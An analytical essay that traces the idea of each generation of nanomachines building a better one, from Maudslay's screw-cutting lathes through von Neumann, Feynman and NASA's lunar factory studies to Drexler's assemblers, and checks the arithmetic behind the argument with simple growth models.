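# The argument that each generation of nanomachines will build a better one

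## What the argument says and the terms it needs

A nanomachine, or molecular machine, is a device of molecular size whose moving parts do a job. Living cells are full of them. The argument is that once people can build even crude nanomachines to order, they can use each generation to build a better one, and so gain control over matter much faster than ordinary engineering would allow. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler made the best-known early statement of this argument in *Engines of Creation* (1986).

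Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The tools that people have limit what they can make.
2. Some of the things that people make are better tools.
3. Molecular machines could make molecular machines.
4. So each generation of molecular machines can improve the next, and can also shorten the wait for it.

A generation here is one round of machines, which people build with the help of the previous round, and the generation time is how long a round takes. Recursive improvement is the pattern in which a machine or technology helps to make a better successor, which then does the same.

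Hardly anyone would dispute that tools limit products, or that some products are tools. Biology also shows that molecular machines can make molecular machines. The ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins amino acids in the order specified by a strand of RNA, and some of the resulting proteins become parts of new ribosomes. Drexler took this as proof that nanomachines can build complex molecules under programmed control. But cells have worked this way for more than three billion years without replacing protein with a better material. Drexler's explanation is that a cell, like a factory that can never close, has no chance to replace its production system. He may well be right, but the ribosome is still evidence only that molecular machines can make others, not that they can make better ones. The conclusion therefore needs the most support, and it combines two separate claims,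 since someone can accept that the next machine will be better and doubt that it will come sooner.

### Assemblers and mechanosynthesis

The argument centres on the assembler, a nanomachine proposed by Drexler that would build structures by holding reactive molecules in chosen positions. It would attach many kinds of small molecule anywhere on the workpiece, whereas a ribosome only adds amino acids to the end of a chain. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the assembler would also use physical force to supply the energy for reactions that do not happen readily on their own.

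Mechanosynthesis, the operation an assembler would perform, is the making of chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting parts. In ordinary chemistry, molecules tumble about in a liquid and react where they happen to meet. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, define mechanosynthesis as positioning and orienting the reactants in three dimensions to direct the bond, without relying on heat, light or electronic excitation. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, use a similar definition and stress precise control over where covalent bonds form. Both teams work at CBN Nano Technologies and do their mechanosynthesis with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a laboratory instrument vastly larger than the molecules it moves. No one has yet built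 an assembler.

Molecular manufacturing is the use of nanomachine systems to produce useful goods, including more production machinery. Bootstrapping is the process of getting from present tools to molecular manufacturing through a series of cruder systems, each good enough to help build the next.

### A precedent in metal

Machine tools are the usual precedent, and the English engineer Henry Maudslay's work on screws is a good example because it is so well documented. A screw-cutting lathe turns a metal bar while a master screw, called the lead screw, moves a cutting tool along it to cut a matching thread. Craftsmen made threads crudely by hand before Maudslay's lathe, according to the Science Museum Group's *Henry Maudslay's original screw-cutting lathe, c.1800*.

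Henry Maudslay's work on screw-cutting lathes is an example of tools making better tools, which then made better ones again. He needed a good screw to build a machine that could make good screws. A 1916 history of toolmaking, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Henry Maudslay*, describes how he got one. He pressed a slanted knife against turning cylinders of wood, tin and other soft materials, made hundreds of screws this way, and put the best into a first lathe a few years before 1800. He followed it with a sturdier lathe in about 1800. Lathes of that design cut the best screws anyone had yet made, and one of those screws was used to mark out the scales of astronomical instruments.

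However, Battison (1966) points out in *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480* that Maudslay's lathe could give the work only the accuracy that its maker had built into it. Copying alone would have reproduced the lead screw's faults indefinitely. Charles Holtzapffel explains in *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws* that Maudslay dealt with these faults by yoking two lead screws together so that the tool followed the average of their motions, turning a screw end for end, and cutting some screws into taps for making dies that would correct small errors in others. One brass screw seven feet long came out within a sixteenth of an inch of its proper length. A lever that shifted the tool slightly as it travelled could then correct that known error in the next screw.

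Maudslay and a friend named Barton each made a 15-inch screw by a different method, and the two matched so exactly that both men thought them perfect. In 1810 the instrument maker Edward Troughton examined the screws under microscopes and found them full of errors, and both men went back to work. The precedent supports recursive improvement, but the gains came from averaging, correction and measurement, and the decisive measurement was made with instruments that no lathe in the series had produced.

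### More machines, better machines, better plans

Discussions of nanotechnology often run together replication, improvement and faster design. They affect the pace in different ways.

Replication is a machine making copies of itself, which increases the number of machines without changing their quality. J. Storrs Hall (2024), in *Nanotechnology*, a primer for policymakers, gives the example of a molecular 3D printer that can print another like itself in a day. One printer becomes 128 after a week, 16,384 after two weeks and about two million after three. After five weeks there are four for every person on Earth, if raw materials and energy hold out. Total output grows with the number of printers, but the last printer still needs a day to print another and can make only what the first could.

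Improvement means building better machines, which does not require many of them. Maudslay, for example, needed only a few lathes. Improvement can either speed up or slow down the pace, because a better machine might finish its successor sooner, but the successor might be so much more complicated that it takes longer to build.

Faster design produces better plans in less time, which directly affects the generation time. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, makes this case in the chapter *The Spiral of Capability*. It contrasts spaceflight, where trying a new idea can take decades, with software, where a test takes minutes or hours. Early molecular manipulators might complete a chemical step in seconds or less and a complex object in hours, so engineers could try ideas almost as fast as they had them. The chapter also identifies a likely bottleneck, the shortage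 of people who understand both chemistry and mechanical design, and suggests that computer simulation could ease it.

Better tools have shortened similar waits before. According to Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers and Progress*, working out the structure of a single protein once took a career, then a decade, then a year, and in the best cases a few months. But a protein's structure describes a machine that already exists. Designing a new one and building it are two further tasks.

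None of the three implies the others. According to Hall, the bacterium *E. coli* can double in 20 minutes, but its descendants are still *E. coli*. A superb lathe does not copy itself, and a brilliant designer can produce plans for machines that no existing tool can build. Speeding up one part of a process also does not speed up the whole in proportion, as Hall warns about fast molecular motors in slow factories. If a generation takes nine months to design and three months to build, instant building would only shorten it from twelve months to nine.

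Copying and improvement can reinforce each other. A thousand copied machines can run a thousand experiments at once, which can lead to a better design, and the better machine can then multiply. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on quantities not given in the four steps of the argument.

### Two small models

Some arithmetic helps here. Both models below are illustrations with invented numbers, not estimates of anything.

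If the first generation takes 10 years and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, the total time is 10 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) years.

| *r* | Time for ten generations | Time for endless generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | just under 20 years | 20 years |
| 0.9 | about 65 years | 100 years |
| 1 | 100 years | no finite time |
| 1.2 | about 260 years | no finite time |

If every generation brings the same gain, *r* = 1 means steady progress and any value above 1 means slowing progress. At *r* = 0.5 the waits are 10 years, 5 years, 2.5 years and so on, and an infinite series of them adds up to 20 years. This can't be taken literally, because design and testing included, the twentieth generation would have to take about ten minutes and the thirtieth about 0.6 seconds.

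The other model leaves time out and looks at the size of the gains. The feedback gain, *k*, is the further improvement that one unit of improvement produces in the next cycle. (The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later used the same quantity in writing about self-improving AI.) One unit leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*² more, and so on. When *k* is below 1 the total comes to

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

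which is 2 units at *k* = 0.5, 10 units at 0.9 and 100 units at 0.99. At *k* = 1 every cycle adds another full unit, above 1 every cycle adds more than the last, and in both cases the total grows without limit. The result is extremely sensitive near 1. Someone who puts *k* at 0.9 when it is really 1 has mistaken unlimited growth for a tenfold gain.

People who talk loosely about acceleration often switch from one model to the other, but shorter waits do not guarantee faster progress. If *r* and *k* are both 0.5, the machines improve by one unit in the first 10 years, half a unit in the next 5, and a quarter in the next 2.5. The rate stays at a tenth of a unit a year, and improvement stops at 2 units in year 20. In general, the yearly rate of improvement changes by a factor of *k*/*r* from one generation to the next, so progress can also speed up while the waits get longer, provided the gains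 grow faster than the waits. Unlimited improvement by a fixed date requires both *r* below 1 and *k* of at least 1.

Innovation researchers have published related but more serious models, in which new technologies arise as combinations of old ones. In *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019), positive feedback produces an "explosion" within finite time. *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution* (2022) builds on the same approach and likens its output, a long stretch of slow growth followed by a sudden steep rise, to economic history. These models track the number of distinct goods, not the quality of any machine. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (Fink and Teimouri, 2019) lets combinations become components themselves, and finds that too much or too little of this recursion hampers the discovery of new technologies.

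### Why the curve bends

No physical quantity that engineers can improve keeps improving for ever. Machining accuracy, for example, is limited by the size of atoms. In 1983 the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi charted achievable machining accuracy over time and projected it forward. Zhang, Yan and Kuriyagawa (2019), in *Manufacturing technologies toward extreme precision*, found his projection close to the state of the art, with the finest processes accurate to better than 0.3 nanometres. An atom is 0.1 to 0.2 nanometres across. Engineers can still reduce the average roughness of a surface to a little below that, but no process can remove less than a whole atom.

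A ceiling of this kind turns an accelerating curve into an S-shape. While a technology is far below its ceiling, each gain can help produce a larger one. Close to the ceiling there is little left to gain, *k* falls below 1 and the curve flattens. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that capability starts at 1, has a ceiling of 100, and would double each generation except that each gain is reduced by the fraction of the ceiling already reached. After four generations it stands at 14.9, where pure doubling would give 16, so the two curves would be very hard to tell apart up to that point. After nine it stands at 99.4, where pure doubling would give 512.

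The argument can survive a limit on improvement, because a limit far above present technology would still leave room for an enormous change. Foresight Institute's chapter argues that molecular manufacturing would push back the limits that materials and manufacturing precision now impose. This amounts to moving from a nearly exhausted curve of improvement to a new one, which would also level off. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's concession that assemblers could expand their toolkits by making new tools but still could not build everything that could exist.

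Judging a real case therefore takes four pieces of information:

- The gain per generation, on a stated measure such as accuracy, speed or range of products, and whether that gain is growing or shrinking.
- The time per generation, counting design, construction, testing and the correction of mistakes. The speed of a single moving part says little about it.
- The outside inputs. Assemblers would need materials, energy and instructions, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle also take from Drexler, and Hall adds that a self-expanding system of factories would need a blueprint for its entire development in advance. Where people and instruments from outside supply most of the improvement, the machines' own *k* may be small however fast the field is moving.
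- The ceiling, and how far below it the technology now stands. A lathe that is out by a sixteenth of an inch has a long way to go, and a polishing process that already removes material one layer of atoms at a time has almost none.

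## 1948 to 1985: machines that make other machines

Between one lathe and the next, Maudslay picked the screws, measured them and decided what to correct. In September 1948 the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine could do without such a person. His talk *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* describes a design for a machine that, given a supply of parts and no human help, would build another machine as complicated as itself.

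### Von Neumann's automaton

Von Neumann used "automaton" to mean a machine that runs by itself according to fixed rules. He imagined one floating in a reservoir among many simple parts, such as rigid girders, switches and "muscles" that contract on a signal. About a dozen kinds of part would be enough. The automaton would catch the parts it needed and join them.

An old argument holds that such a machine could never copy itself. It would need a complete description of itself, but the description would be part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on for ever. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, list this among the common objections to self-reproducing machines. Von Neumann got round it with four components:

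- a constructor, *A*, which builds whatever machine an instruction describes
- a copier, *B*, which duplicates an instruction without carrying it out
- a controller, *C*, which sets *A* and *B* to work in the right order
- a stored description, *I*, which is a string of parts that works like a punched tape

The first three together make up a machine, *D*, which *I* describes. The controller has *A* build a second *D*, has *B* copy *I*, puts the copy into the new *D* and releases the finished machine. The new machine now has everything the old one had, including the description. There is no endless regress, because *I* describes only *D*, not itself. The process uses *I* first as instructions and then as an object to copy. Living cells use DNA in both ways, though nobody knew its structure in 1948.

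If the description also covers another machine, *F*, the automaton makes an *F* as well as a copy of itself. A random change to the part of the description that covers *D* will usually ruin the machine, but a change to the part that covers *F* will not, and all the descendants will make the altered *F*. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, traces to this work the idea that a self-reproducing machine could also be a general-purpose manufacturing machine.

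### The complexity threshold

Organisms reproduce without losing complexity, and over long periods evolution has increased it. Judging by ordinary machines, though, each generation should be simpler than the one that built it, because a machine that builds another must somehow contain a full description of it, plus the equipment to act on that description.

Von Neumann thought that machines below a certain minimum complexity can probably make only simpler machines, while those above it can make their equals or machines more complex than themselves. In 1949 he guessed that the minimum would be in the millions of simple parts, and said that above it the process could become explosive. The feedback gain *k* has a similar threshold at 1, but von Neumann was thinking of each machine's complexity, not its performance.

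People had talked about machines breeding machines long before von Neumann, mostly as satire or philosophy. His version was the first precise one because he stated what the machine starts with, what it does in what order, and what counts as success, so others could check whether it works. He later worked out a stricter version on an endless checkerboard, where each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. Freitas and Gilbreath credit him with formally demonstrating that a pattern on this board can act as a general-purpose computer, build any machine that can be made from the kinds of part available to it, and reproduce itself.

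Von Neumann was much more precise about copying than about improvement. His threshold claim depends on a measure of complexity, and he never settled on one. He explained how a fixed constructor can build something more complex than itself, but the extra complexity comes from a longer instruction that the constructor does not write. In nature, mutation and selection produce that instruction, and in a factory engineers would. As Freitas and Gilbreath note, von Neumann largely did not address whether a line of machines could become successively better. He also assumed ready-made parts, and admitted that this left out half of the problem, perhaps the more important half.

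So he refuted one serious objection, that machines can never make machines as good as themselves. A proponent of recursive improvement still needs to explain where the better designs come from.

### Feynman's shrinking machine shop

Von Neumann's parts had no particular size, but the American physicist Richard Feynman cared mainly about size. His *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), the printed text of a December 1959 lecture, suggested how people with ordinary tools could work down towards the scale of atoms.

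Feynman began with the mechanical hands that workers in nuclear plants used to handle radioactive material. The operator moves levers, and "slave" hands some distance away make the same movements. He proposed that skilled machinists build electric slave hands at a quarter of the usual size. The operator would use these to make a quarter-size lathe, quarter-size tools, and another set of hands at one-sixteenth of the usual size, then wire the new hands directly to the original levers and repeat the process. Feynman would also make ten sets of hands at the first step and have each of them make ten at the next, all moving in unison.

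A centimetre is ten million times as long as a nanometre. If each step shrinks the machines by a factor of four, eleven steps are too few (4¹¹ is about 4.2 million) and twelve are enough (4¹² is about 16.8 million). The table follows a part that starts out 1 centimetre long, with a possible error of 10 micrometres, roughly the accuracy Feynman assumed for car parts.

| Step | Length of the part | Permitted error, in proportion | Sets of hands |
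|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 cm | 10 micrometres | the original levers |
| 3 | 0.16 mm | 160 nanometres | 1,000 |
| 6 | 2.4 micrometres | 2.4 nanometres | 1 million |
| 8 | 150 nanometres | 0.15 nanometres | 100 million |
| 10 | 9.5 nanometres | 0.01 nanometres | 10 billion |
| 12 | 0.6 nanometres | 0.0006 nanometres | 1 trillion |

Materials are no obstacle. Each step makes ten times as many machines as the one before, but each machine has a sixty-fourth of the volume, so the total material falls by a factor of 6.4. Feynman calculated that a billion lathes at 1/4000 scale would contain less than 2 percent of the material in one full-size lathe.

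The error column is more of a problem. At step 6 the permitted error is about ten atoms, and Feynman stopped shrinking his imaginary car there, at about a millimetre across. By step 8 the permitted error is the width of a single atom, and smaller figures are meaningless for a tool that cuts or grinds. Feynman saw an opportunity at this scale, because two machines that are each exactly 100 atoms high are identical. But a lathe removes material in bulk and can't control how many atoms it takes off, so the last third of the process needs another way of making things.

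Long before that, growing imprecision could make the machines useless. Feynman's example was the pantograph, a jointed linkage that copies a movement at a smaller size. If each pantograph makes a smaller one, the play in the joints grows relative to the size of the device until the last one shakes too badly to work. For example, if a machine starts with errors of one part in a thousand and the relative error doubles at each step, the error reaches 6.4 percent after six steps and exceeds the size of the parts after ten.

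Feynman's remedy was to stop at every level and improve the precision of the equipment before going on. An operator could correct a small lead screw by grinding it back and forth against a reversible nut. Rubbing three plates together in pairs makes them flat. The third plate is needed because two can fit each other perfectly when one is hollow and the other domed, but three can all fit one another only if they are all flat. Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 4)* gives the example of amateur astronomers, who grind telescope mirrors by hand far more accurately than their hands can move.

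Von Neumann had given a numerical example of the same kind in the discussion after his 1948 talk. A machine that makes one error in 10 billion operations will make about 100 in a problem that takes a trillion, so its answer is worthless. If three such machines run side by side, compare results after every operation and accept the majority result, the chance of failure on the whole problem drops to about one in 33 million. As with Maudslay's paired screws, comparing imperfect devices gave a result that none of them could have given alone.

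This extra work only keeps the new lathe as accurate, relative to its size, as the old one. Each of Feynman's generations is smaller and more numerous than the last, but he did not claim that later steps would go faster. He called the programme very long and very difficult. Each level would also need some new design, because physical effects do not all scale in the same way. At small sizes, oil becomes too thick to lubricate with, the grain of metals causes problems, and molecular attraction makes parts stick, so that a nut unscrewed from a tiny bolt would not fall off.

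Nobody seems to have tried the full sequence, so it has not been shown to work or to fail. Feynman offered $1,000 for a working electric motor that would fit in a cube 1/64 of an inch on a side, and the engineer William McLellan built one, from 13 parts, within a year. But the sequence requires a small workshop that can make a smaller workshop, not just a very small motor. The working micromotors of the late 1980s came from lithography, the process chip makers use to pattern silicon. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, researchers at the Japanese firm Nippondenso made a working electric car 4.8 millimetres long in 1994, but they put its 24 parts together by hand with a micromanipulator, and each car cost more than a full-size luxury car. Several laboratories had begun to develop desktop "microfactories" by 2004. One group, at Berkeley, described its aim as minimal bootstrapping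 rather than self-replication. Foresight Institute's *The Problem* states that there had been no coordinated effort to follow Feynman's path and no serious study of whether it would work.

### NASA's lunar factory

Engineers did study self-reproduction seriously, but for machines far larger than nanomachines. In 1979 a NASA workshop considered making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting from 100 tons of machinery. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the workshop's estimates as 6,000 years for a factory that made only solar cells, and less than 20 for one that first made more factories. The slower factory would make about 167 tons of cells a year. If each factory could instead copy itself once a year (a rate chosen here only for illustration), there would be 1,024 factories after ten years, and together they could make all the cells in about six more.

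NASA followed this with a ten-week study in the summer of 1980, in which a team of four produced two main designs. *Feasibility*, the engineering part of their chapter in the final report, describes both. In one, every factory has a plant for refining lunar soil, a plant for making parts, a production line for useful goods, and a "universal constructor" that assembles new factories. Each factory builds three others and then switches to useful production, so three generations give 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories. The other design is a single factory that grows. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe its 100-ton "seed", a disc that expands as mining robots bring in soil and paving robots melt soil with focused sunlight to make the floor.

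Closure is the engineering term for the degree to which a system can supply its own materials, parts and assembly. The team aimed for complete closure, with a finished factory that would need only lunar soil and sunlight. They argued that this was plausible but did not strictly prove it, which would have required a list of every screw, spring and gear in the factory. They also allowed that shipping the computer chips from Earth might be more practical.

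Small gaps in closure matter more than they appear to. If a 100-ton factory could make 95 percent of itself (another invented figure), each copy would need 5 tons from Earth. The first 1,023 copies would need more than 5,000 tons, and the shipments would have to double each time the number of factories doubled.

The team proposed to close the gap in four phases. In the first, a robot would assemble a duplicate of itself from supplied parts, and the duplicate would have to do the same, which the team called the Fertility Test. In the second, the robot would also have to make other useful objects. In the third, it would get only metal bars, sheets and ingots, so the system would have to make its own parts and the machines that make them. In the fourth, it would get only ore and soil. Each phase removes some outside help, which is a sensible way to measure progress towards self-sufficiency,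 but it doesn't measure whether the machines improve.

The team distinguished replication from what they called evolution, a change to a machine's subunits that makes it more complex. They expected later factories to be better than earlier ones through what Freitas and Gilbreath call "remote design and control", meaning that people on Earth would draw up the better plans and send them to the Moon. Von Neumann's scheme divided the labour in the same way.

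Freitas and Zachary described one loop that might reinforce itself. Robots that make robots lower the price of robots, which creates more uses for them, more demand and more automation, and so makes robots cheaper again. They compared this with using computers to help make computers, and cited a Japanese company, Fujitsu Fanuc, that was about to open a plant where 100 staff would supervise robots making other robots. However, the loop works through prices and markets, and people still design the robots.

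Charles Rosen, who had founded the robotics division at Stanford Research Institute, came closest to the full argument. In 1981, during the discussion of a paper on the lunar factory, he suggested a modular robot system that would grow the way early lathes had, with each lathe making parts for a better one. He added that nobody had done the exercise. Neither the National Science Foundation nor NASA paid for it.

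A later lunar plan did put improvement ahead of copying. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) would start with equipment that cannot reproduce itself and upgrade it until it can make everything it needs. Their simple modelling suggests that landing 12 tonnes on the Moon over about 20 years could be enough. They say the system might never copy itself, because each generation could keep making something significantly more advanced (passage reproduced in Fabbaloo's *3D Printing the Key to the Solar System*, 2016).

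### Drexler's protein machines

Drexler was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Space Systems Laboratory when he published *Molecular engineering* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 1981. The paper (Drexler, 1981) begins with Feynman's lecture but proposes building up from molecules instead of working down from larger machines. Drexler argued that technology that works downward handles atoms in bulk, so the graininess of matter spoils its products as they shrink. Biology works upward from molecules, and he argued that an engineer who borrowed its tools could avoid this problem.

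The first generation of nanomachines would be made of proteins. Chemists could already write artificial genes and have bacteria make the corresponding proteins, and proteins can assemble themselves into complicated machinery. The ribosome, which contains more than 50 different proteins, can assemble itself in a test tube. Drexler also matched the parts of ordinary machines to molecules found in nature. Collagen fibres act as cables, certain single chemical bonds can serve as bearings, and the structure that turns a bacterium's tail is a reversible motor. He argued that engineers could use such components to build molecular arms that hold a reactive group in place with atomic precision.

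In 1981 nobody could predict how a protein would fold from its amino acid sequence, which was an obvious obstacle to designing one. Drexler replied that designing a protein that folds predictably is easier than predicting how a natural one folds. Natural selection only requires that a protein fold reliably, so its fold need not be predictable or especially stable. An engineer can pick sequences whose folds are both. A protein 1,000 amino acids long has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, so even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, there would be 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from.

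That number shows that good designs exist, but a blind search at those odds would be hopeless. Drexler's more persuasive argument, that designers could place charged groups and other stabilising features on purpose, held up well. In a 1988 note he cited a small protein that chemists had designed from scratch, even though the general problem of predicting natural folds was still unsolved. The protein's stability was 22 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 to 9 for typical natural proteins of similar size.

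Protein machines would be limited by their need for water and moderate temperatures, so Drexler wanted them to build a second generation of machines from compact structures with strong bonds in all three dimensions. These machines could work at low pressure and extreme temperatures. They could also handle fragments too reactive to survive in water, and force them into place. Drexler speculated that they could make most structures of technological interest.

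Drexler wrote that a critic who denied this was feasible would have to hold that protein design would remain impossible indefinitely, that complex machines cannot consist of protein, or that protein machines cannot build the second generation. The 1988 note addresses the first claim, and cells are good evidence against the second. His argument is weakest against the third. He pointed out that organic chemists can make rigid, strained and unusual structures, and that a machine could select one bond among many by its position. Both points are reasonable, but he gave no sequence of reactions by which a protein machine would make even one part of its successor. He acknowledged that he was arguing from analogy and not from detailed designs.

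Drexler argued in 1981 that organisms had not made such machines because evolution can only reach designs through small steps, which is why bone is inferior to graphite composite. A designer has more freedom because the intermediate stages do not have to keep an animal alive, though each must still work well enough to build the next.

His argument about mistakes was stronger. Some cells copy DNA with about one error in 100 billion units, and checking can make a sloppy process accurate. The final error rate is roughly the rate of mistakes multiplied by the share of mistakes that inspection misses. If one part in 10,000 is faulty and inspection misses one in 1,000 of the faulty parts, about one in 10 million of all the parts made will be faulty and get through.

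Feynman had also considered building molecules atom by atom, but joked that the method would be useless because chemists would have learned to make anything by the time physicists could do it. Drexler started from the chemists' work, which changed what a generation has to achieve. Feynman's machines would go through about a dozen generations of much the same workshop, with the danger that errors would gradually build up. Drexler's machines would be at molecular scale from the start, and the second generation would gain its new abilities from a better material. His plan needed only one transition, but it was a large one that no machine had ever made.

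The 1981 paper does not estimate how long either generation would take, or claim that a third would arrive sooner. It barely discusses copying, except to remark that labour costs could approach zero even for making more production equipment. By 1985, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler was lecturing widely on "replicating assemblers", which would combine that paper's chemistry with self-reproduction.

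## 1986: Drexler's case for a leap in technology

In *Engines of Creation*, his book for general readers, Drexler took the sequence well beyond a second generation of machines. Assemblers would copy themselves until there were enough of them to make things in bulk. Computers would take over the design work, and assemblers would then build faster computers. Drexler expected a great leap in ability, after which many fields of technology would have little left to improve.

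### Protein first, then something tougher

Chapter 1 keeps the plan of the 1981 paper, in which protein machines build a second generation out of tougher materials. Drexler compares the protein machines to people, who build machines of steel with hands of flesh and bone.

Drexler's example is an enzyme-like machine that builds a diamond fibre by adding carbon atoms to a small spot, layer upon layer. The fibre would be more than fifty times as strong as the same weight of aluminium. Later machines would be made of such materials and could use nearly all the reactive molecules that chemists use. He expected the programmable ones, called assemblers, to build almost any stable arrangement of atoms.

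| What comes next | Who or what builds it | What it adds | Support for this step in 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein machines | Bacteria with artificial genes | Chemical reactions that engineers choose | Enzymes and ribosomes do similar work in cells |
| Tougher machines, including assemblers | Protein machines | Work in extreme conditions with highly reactive molecules | Analogy with laboratory chemistry |
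| Very small, fast computers | Assemblers | Quicker design | Calculation |
| Products near the limits of natural law | Assemblers, following the computers' designs | Strength, speed and precision | Known properties of materials such as diamond |

The second row has the weakest support. No known enzyme makes diamond, and Drexler still had no sequence of reactions by which a protein machine would make it. He answered some more general doubts, such as whether heat or quantum uncertainty would make molecular machinery unreliable, by pointing out that such machinery already works in cells. This answers those doubts well, but it doesn't show that a protein machine could make diamond.

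Some structures covered by "almost any stable arrangement" could also be impossible to build a few atoms at a time, because they might not be stable until they are finished. A stone arch, for example, is stable once it is complete, but without scaffolding it falls down halfway through construction.

### Sixty-eight billion copies in ten hours

A single assembler would be useless for making anything large enough to see, so Drexler needed a great many of them. He described how to get them in chapter 4, in a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints. His assembler is a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. It contains about a million atoms, enough for ten thousand moving parts of a hundred atoms each. A device behind the box reads a tape and signals the arm to move or change tools, while conveyors bring in molecules.

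To copy itself, the system needs more than one arm. Drexler allowed another million atoms or so for each extra arm, a similar amount for parts such as the tape reader, and about 100 million for a simple computer. This comes to less than 150 million, which he rounded up to a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, a copy takes

1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,000 seconds

or just under 17 minutes. If only the original machine made copies, there would be 36 of them after ten hours. But each copy makes copies too, so the number doubles every 1,000 seconds, and 36 doublings give 2³⁶, or about 68.7 billion machines.

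The arithmetic is right. Drexler only roughly estimated what the machines would weigh. If the atoms are mostly carbon, one replicator weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams and all 68.7 billion weigh 1.4 milligrams. Another eight hours or so of doubling would bring the total to a ton, which agrees with his estimate of less than a day.

Copying matters so much to Drexler's case because of the time it saves. A replicator working alone at the same speed would need about 1.6 trillion years to make a kilogram of anything, while replicators that keep doubling in number would need fifteen and a half hours.

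The calculation depends most heavily on the figure of a million atoms a second, for which Drexler gave two reasons. First, fast enzymes, such as carbonic anhydrase, process almost a million molecules a second. Second, short arms can move back and forth more often than long ones. An assembler arm would be about 50 million times shorter than a human arm, so it could swing about 50 million times as often. For the assembler, a million movements a second would be like a person moving an arm about once a minute.

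Neither reason fully accounts for the work an assembler would do. Carbonic anhydrase repeats one small reaction on whatever molecule drifts in, whereas an assembler would have to pick up the right molecule, bring it to the right place, wait for the bond to form and perhaps change tools before the next one. A ribosome works more like this, and in a fast-growing bacterium it adds about 20 amino acids, or roughly 300 atoms, a second. Bacteria can still double in 20 minutes because each has tens of thousands of ribosomes working at once. In Drexler's calculation, the replicator would match bacteria with a single arm, because he left out its other arms as a further margin of safety.

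The table keeps his billion atoms and changes only the speed.

| Atoms placed per second | Time to make one copy | Time to reach 68.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 10 hours |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 6 weeks |
| 300 (about the pace of one ribosome) | 39 days | 3.8 years |
| 1 | 32 years | 1,100 years |

Even the third row would be remarkable for a manufacturing technology. The fourth would be useless.

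Accuracy matters as well. If one atom in a billion were misplaced, each copy would contain one mistake on average, and only about 37 percent of copies would be perfect. At one in 100 billion, the rate Drexler cited for the best copying of DNA, about one copy in a hundred would contain a mistake. Some mistakes would be harmless, but the 1,000 seconds don't include time to check for the others.

The replicator would also need a way to get rid of heat, and a new tape for each copy. Drexler wrote that the tape would carry instructions for building everything, including the tape, which sounds like the endless regress that von Neumann had avoided by using a separate copier for the tape. The same remedy would work here.

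Even if all of this works, the last of the 68.7 billion machines is no better than the first. The image of replicators doubling in a bottle also started the long argument about "gray goo", runaway replicators that consume everything around them. According to Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, Drexler and others later concluded that microscopic replicating assemblers were far from the most efficient way to manufacture with atomic precision. The argument for recursive improvement depends very little on these assemblers.

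### Computers that design the next machine

The better plans have to come from somewhere, and in chapter 5 Drexler proposed that they would come from automated engineering. He meant the use of computers to do engineering design, ending with systems that turn a broad specification into a detailed design with little or no human help. The loop works like this:

1. Design software helps engineers develop molecular machines, and so brings the first assemblers sooner.
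2. Assemblers build computers that are much smaller and faster.
3. The new computers run the design software faster and produce better machines, including better computers.

This is recursive improvement in the full sense, because machines also do the design work that von Neumann and the NASA team had left to human engineers.

Drexler's main evidence that software could invent things was EURISKO, a program by the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat. EURISKO searched for good designs by applying rules of thumb, which it could also alter. In 1981 it helped Lenat win a national tournament in which players designed fleets of imaginary warships, and it helped him win again the next year after the organisers changed the rules. But even this program, the best example available in 1986, relied on a person for much of the improvement. Lenat put his own share of the credit at about 60 percent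 and the program's at 40. He had looked over its results each morning and steered it away from bad ideas.

To show how fast a mature system could be, Drexler imagined an electronic device built like a brain. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres a second and electronic signals about a million times faster, so he estimated that the device could think about a million times faster than a person. Every ten seconds it would do as much design work as an engineer does in a year. It would be a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, drawing 15 megawatts and cooled by three tons of water a minute.

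These figures fit together well:

- **Work.** Ten seconds at a million times human speed equals 10 million seconds of human thought, or about 2,800 hours. A person who works eight hours a day, every day of the year, puts in 2,920.
- **Power.** Fifteen megawatts is a million times 15 watts. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so Drexler simply assumed that a machine a million times faster would use about a million times the power.
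- **Cooling.** Three tons of water a minute is 50 kilograms a second. To carry off 15 megawatts, the water must warm up by about 72°C, so if it goes in at room temperature it comes out just short of boiling.
- **Size.** Drexler thought that the brain's circuits, rebuilt by assemblers, would fit into a cubic centimetre, with a tiny computer at each connection between nerve cells. If there are 100 trillion connections, each has room for a cube about 215 nanometres on a side. A computer of 100 million atoms, packed as densely as diamond, would be a cube of about 83 nanometres.

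Drexler did the engineering calculations carefully, but they establish only how fast a thinking machine would be, assuming someone knows how to make one. He was relying on a copy of the brain's structure with "the right programming", and nobody in 1986 knew what the right programming was. Hardware a million times faster would not supply it, because a program that designs bad gears would still design bad gears at the higher speed.

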